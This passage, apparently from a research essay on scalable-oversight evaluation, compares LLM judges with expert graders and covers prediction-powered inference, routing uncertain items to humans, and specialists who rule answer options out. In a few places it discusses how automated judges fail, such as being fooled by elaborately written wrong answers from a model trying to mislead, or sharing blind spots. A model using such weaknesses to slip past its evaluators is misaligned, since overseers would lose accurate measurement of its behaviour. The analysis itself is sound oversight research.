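| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed | 1.98 |
| Doctors | – | – | 1.20 |

Some of the comparisons were inconclusive, so a judge that failed to match the experts wasn't necessarily far off. Matching the experts' average score also doesn't show that a judge graded well, because it can still disagree with them about individual answers. Pairs of doctors had an average kappa of 0.32, compared with 0.22 for pairs of one doctor and one model, though the doctors' discussions probably raised their figure. The models agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.53, so agreement among several automated judges is poor evidence that they are right.

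The automated judges did worst on demographic bias. They gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding it, although the doctors had marked some answers down. Adding more models didn't help, because they all made the same mistake. The best weighted combination of judges matched the doctors on five criteria, one more than Claude alone, while a simple average of all five models matched them on only one. The researchers chose those weights to fit the doctors' scores on these same answers, so the combination might do worse on new answers.

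The doctors were also biased toward answers written by other clinicians, for which their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as high. Their grades were a consensus among six general practitioners, four of whom had three years' experience, so a model whose grades differed from theirs was not necessarily wrong.

The rubrics probably explain much of the contrast with HealthBench. A HealthBench criterion can specify the medicine and the dose, so the judge needs little medical knowledge to check it. With the Rwandan rubric, the judge has to know the medical consensus to decide whether an answer agrees with it. Williams and colleagues also used a simple prompt with four examples, and they expect that adding Rwandan clinical guidelines might narrow the gap. Writing more specific criteria or adding guidelines would require experts to write down more of what they know.

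A general rubric can work if experts have developed and tested it for a narrow task. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025) used a validated nine-part instrument for judging summaries of patients' records. Its best automated judge took 22 seconds per evaluation and had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human evaluators (1 is perfect agreement). Summaries are easier to judge than advice in one respect, because the judge can compare them with the record.

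Even a good rubric covers only the faults its writer thought of. In EuroExec, a judge using the experts' checklists ranked the models correctly but misjudged how often some of them met a requirement. In an oversight test, new protocols may also lead to new kinds of error. A checklist for medical advice might require a dose and a warning about side effects, and an answer could include both but rest on an invented clinical trial.

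### Judges calibrated on experts' decisions

Experts often can't say in advance what they look for, but they can explain their judgment of a particular answer. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, used such explanations to build automated judges. They interviewed senior specialists, including former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, about specific AI outputs. They turned the recurring reasoning into written standards, then asked a largely separate group of experts to apply them.

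When those experts disagreed, a senior expert made the final decision, and the team revised any standard that kept causing disputes. After these revisions, the team froze the standards and adjusted the automated judge until it reproduced the experts' labels. Otherwise, the team could have raised the judge's agreement with the experts by changing the standards to suit the judge.

The first application was AI reporting of news. One judge classified each source in an answer as one of six types and marked whether a state controlled it. Another labeled the answer as politically neutral or leaning in a particular direction. The table reports agreement between experts as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Each judge's score is its F1 against the settled expert labels on a held-out test set, averaged with equal weight for each category.

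| Decision | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Automated judge (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| State control | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The two columns use different scales, so the table doesn't show whether the judge agreed with experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. For neutrality, the published figures allow a rough conversion. The judge matched the expert label in 86% of cases, and about 62% of the answers were not neutral, which implies a kappa of about 0.70, close to the 0.72 between experts. The judge had a slightly easier target, though, because settled labels contain fewer errors than a single expert's verdicts.

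The judge agreed less with the experts on whole answers, which are what an oversight test has to score. Its ranking of individual sources by quality had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' ranking, but the correlation was 0.37 for the overall sourcing of an answer. Averaging over an answer's sources probably shrinks the differences between answers, which makes the answers harder to rank.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to devise their own judges without expert standards. Those judges did much worse, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.16 for whole answers, so the experts contributed something the agents didn't work out for themselves. But nobody tried giving an ordinary model only the finished standards, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the interviews and calibration.

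The interviews took several hundred hours across several fields. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, 300 hours would cost $30,000, more than half the price of the cheapest test of a five-point rise. People this senior would probably charge more. The team must also find new experts and write new standards for each field. It has so far reported results only for news, and judging whether a source is a newspaper or a think tank takes much less expertise than judging whether a treatment is safe.

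### Combining many automated grades with a few expert verdicts

Researchers can use a biased judge without trusting it. The judge grades a large number of outputs, and experts judge a random sample that the judge grades too. The sample shows how lenient or harsh the judge is on average, and the researchers adjust for that:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average automated grade} + \text{average of (expert verdict} - \text{automated grade)}$$

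The first average covers the large set of outputs that only the judge has graded, and the second covers the experts' sample. Suppose the judge passes 78% of the large set and, on the sample, passes 8 percentage points more than the experts do. The estimated pass rate is then 78% minus 8 points, or 70%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Across repeated samples, the estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, as long as the experts are right.

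The judge's quality still determines how much expert time the method saves. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for its precision. Suppose that experts judge 200 outputs and the automated judge grades another 10,000. The true pass rate is 70%, and the judge also passes 70% overall but disagrees with the experts on 15% of outputs. The variance of the estimate is

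$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.15}{200} = 0.000771$$

which gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The 200 expert verdicts alone would have a standard error of 3.2 points. To reach 2.8 points without the judge, researchers would need 0.21 / 0.000771, or about 272 expert verdicts. The 10,000 automated grades are therefore worth about 72 expert verdicts.

More automated grades would hardly help, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 outputs on which the researchers measure the judge's errors. With a million automated grades, the estimate would be as precise as one from 280 expert verdicts.

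A refined version gives the automated grades less weight when the judge is less reliable. In this example the best weight is about 0.63, which makes the estimate as precise as one from 336 expert verdicts. The next table varies only how often the judge agrees with the experts.

| Judge's agreement with experts | Basic version equals | Weighted version equals |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 165 expert verdicts | 238 expert verdicts |
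| 85% | 272 | 336 |
| 95% | 775 | 836 |

With 75% agreement, the basic version is worse than using the 200 expert verdicts alone. The weighted version avoids this if researchers can estimate the best weight accurately, which is difficult with a small sample.

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is riskier still. It estimates how often the judge passes good outputs and fails bad ones, then uses those rates to correct the judge's overall pass rate. In the example with 85% agreement, its result would be only as precise as one from 136 expert verdicts, by Chen and colleagues' formula. The correction divides by a number well below one, which magnifies the sampling error.

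*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives a simple rule for comparisons between two systems. Both systems answer the same questions, and researchers calculate the difference between their scores on each question, once using human verdicts and once using automated grades. If automated grades are plentiful, the share of human verdicts saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and automated differences. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the verdicts, and a correlation of 0.3 saves about 9%. An automated judge could therefore get the average score right for both systems and still save few verdicts, if its differences on individual questions don't match the human ones.

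### What the correction costs in an oversight test

A model working alone can produce extra outputs cheaply, but in an oversight test a non-expert has to work through the protocol to produce each one. If that takes 20 minutes at $20 an hour, each output costs $6.67 before grading, and 10,000 outputs cost about $67,000.

With 1,000 extra outputs instead of 10,000, the weighted version keeps most of the benefit and is as precise as 305 expert verdicts. Those extra outputs would cost about $6,700. If experts take 15 minutes per verdict at $100 an hour, having them judge another 105 outputs would give the same precision for about $3,300, including the participants' time. With oncologists at $500 an hour, the 105 extra verdicts would cost about $13,800, and the automated grades would be worth having. They would also be worth having if a weak model replaced the participants, but the test would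 then no longer involve people.

The correction for one protocol doesn't apply to another. A judge that scores short answers from ordinary chat accurately may score long ones from debate too high, so researchers need a new sample of expert verdicts for each protocol. They can't reuse old verdicts after a revision, but the method reduces the number of new ones they need.

Prediction-powered inference also can't correct the experts' mistakes. If those mistakes make a true pass rate of 70% look like 66%, it only gives a more precise estimate of 66%.

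### Dividing the items between people and models

Researchers can send experts only the items on which the automated judge is unsure, rather than a random sample. Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, with raters from Prolific in place of experts. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate. An AI rater with a search engine checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the same verdict.

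The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the human raters' majority verdict was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human raters. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave different groups of people different parts of the AI rater's work. Some saw only its search results and quotations, which they could check for themselves. They were right on 79% of the sentences that the AI rater got right, compared with 71% for people without help, and did no worse than unaided people on the sentences it got wrong. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict tended to follow them, so they did better still when it was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unaided people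 when it was wrong. Showing people two opposing arguments, similar to a one-turn debate, neither helped nor harmed their accuracy.

Giving raters quotations to help with the 280 uncertain sentences raised the combined accuracy by two points, to 91.3%. Part of that gain may have come from practice, because raters in that round could have taken part in earlier ones. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing people the AI rater's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than giving them no help. Results from newcomers may therefore not apply to specialists who judge outputs every week.

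If experts judged only the 280 uncertain sentences, they would have 85% less work. But the AI rater was wrong on about 125 of the other 1,638 sentences, and the experts would never see those mistakes. Even if the experts judged all 280 correctly, overall accuracy could not exceed about 93.5%.

Confident mistakes are a particular danger in oversight, where the model being judged may be trying to persuade. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, studied a very cheap judge called JEV that passes uncertain cases to GPT-6, a stronger model. JEV's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right on ordinary comparisons, but less so when the wrong answer was written in a more elaborate style, as a misleading model might write it.

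The savings also shrink on difficult work. JEV trailed GPT-6 by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic. On two new sets of questions where JEV trailed by 14 points, the combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy only by passing 74% of the cases to GPT-6. If experts replaced GPT-6 on a task like that, they would still do about three quarters of the judging.

### Specialists who only rule answers out

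Specialists can also help to score questions too broad for any one of them, like the cardiologist who could only rule out the heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* gives the general formula for calculating a model's accuracy from such labels. If each question has *K* options, one of them right, and the label rules out one of the *K* − 1 wrong ones at random, a wrong answer matches the label with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If *A* is the model's accuracy, the rate *r* at which it picks ruled-out options is

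$$r = \frac{1-A}{K-1}$$

so its accuracy is

$$A = 1 - (K-1)\,r$$

If a model picks the ruled-out option on 20 of 300 four-option questions, *r* is 6.7% and the estimated accuracy is 80%. The standard error is 4.3 points, compared with 2.3 points if researchers had the correct answer to all 300 questions. Matching that precision would take 3.5 times as many ruling-out labels as correct answers, or 71 times as many if the questions had 16 options and the model were right only 20% of the time.

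The formula works only if every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. To ensure this, researchers choose a specialist at random for each question and ask only whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. With four options, about a quarter of the replies will be yes, and a yes reveals the correct answer. If researchers combine the yes and no replies, 400 replies at 80% accuracy are about as informative as 186 correct answers.

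A hospital that sent each case to the most relevant department would break this assumption. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of four-option cases and, when it is wrong, always picks the most tempting wrong diagnosis. If specialists rule out that diagnosis in one case in six instead of one in three, *r* falls to 3.3%, and the model appears 90% accurate instead of 80%.

Specialists' mistakes also matter more than usual, because the formula multiplies them by *K* − 1. If 2% of the labels in the four-option example rule out the correct answer, the estimated accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time falls to about 76%.

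No specialists took part in the experiments. The researchers generated the ruling-out labels from existing answer keys, which shows that the formula works when its assumptions hold. They didn't test how often a cardiologist would wrongly rule out a heart condition, or what happens when a disease belongs to two specialties. The researchers also used the labels to guide an automatic search for better AI workflows, which beat manually designed ones on three benchmarks. They tried two ways of scoring the workflows and reported the better one, so the true advantage may be somewhat smaller than reported.

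### Where the experts' hours go

| Substitute | Expert work before the first test | Expert work for each new protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric with an automated judge | Writing criteria for every question | Checking a sample for faults the rubric misses |
| Calibrated judge | Interviews, standards and labels for each field | Checking that the judge still agrees with experts |
| Prediction-powered inference | Little | Judging a random sample from each arm |
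| Experts judge only uncertain items | Labels to set the confidence threshold | Judging the uncertain items and some confident ones |
| Specialists rule options out | Dividing the options between fields | None if the questions stay the same |

Prediction-powered inference can reduce expert hours, and so can sending experts only the uncertain items, but both depend on a judge that already agrees closely with experts. Ruling out options usually takes more verdicts than a conventional answer key, so its main benefit is making it possible to score some questions that no single specialist could answer.

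Rubrics and calibrated judges mostly move the experts' work to the start, which saves time only if researchers reuse them. Suppose an expert takes an hour to write a rubric for one question, and would take 15 minutes to judge an answer directly. For 100 questions, the rubrics take 100 hours and directly judging one protocol's answers takes 25, so the two methods take equal time over four protocols. Over ten protocols, the rubrics save 150 hours, less whatever time the experts spend checking the judge. If each rubric takes three hours to write, the two methods take equal time over twelve protocols.

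Rubrics therefore suit the repeated trials of the outer loop better than they suit a single test. The final test still needs new verdicts from experts who have seen neither the rubric nor the earlier results.
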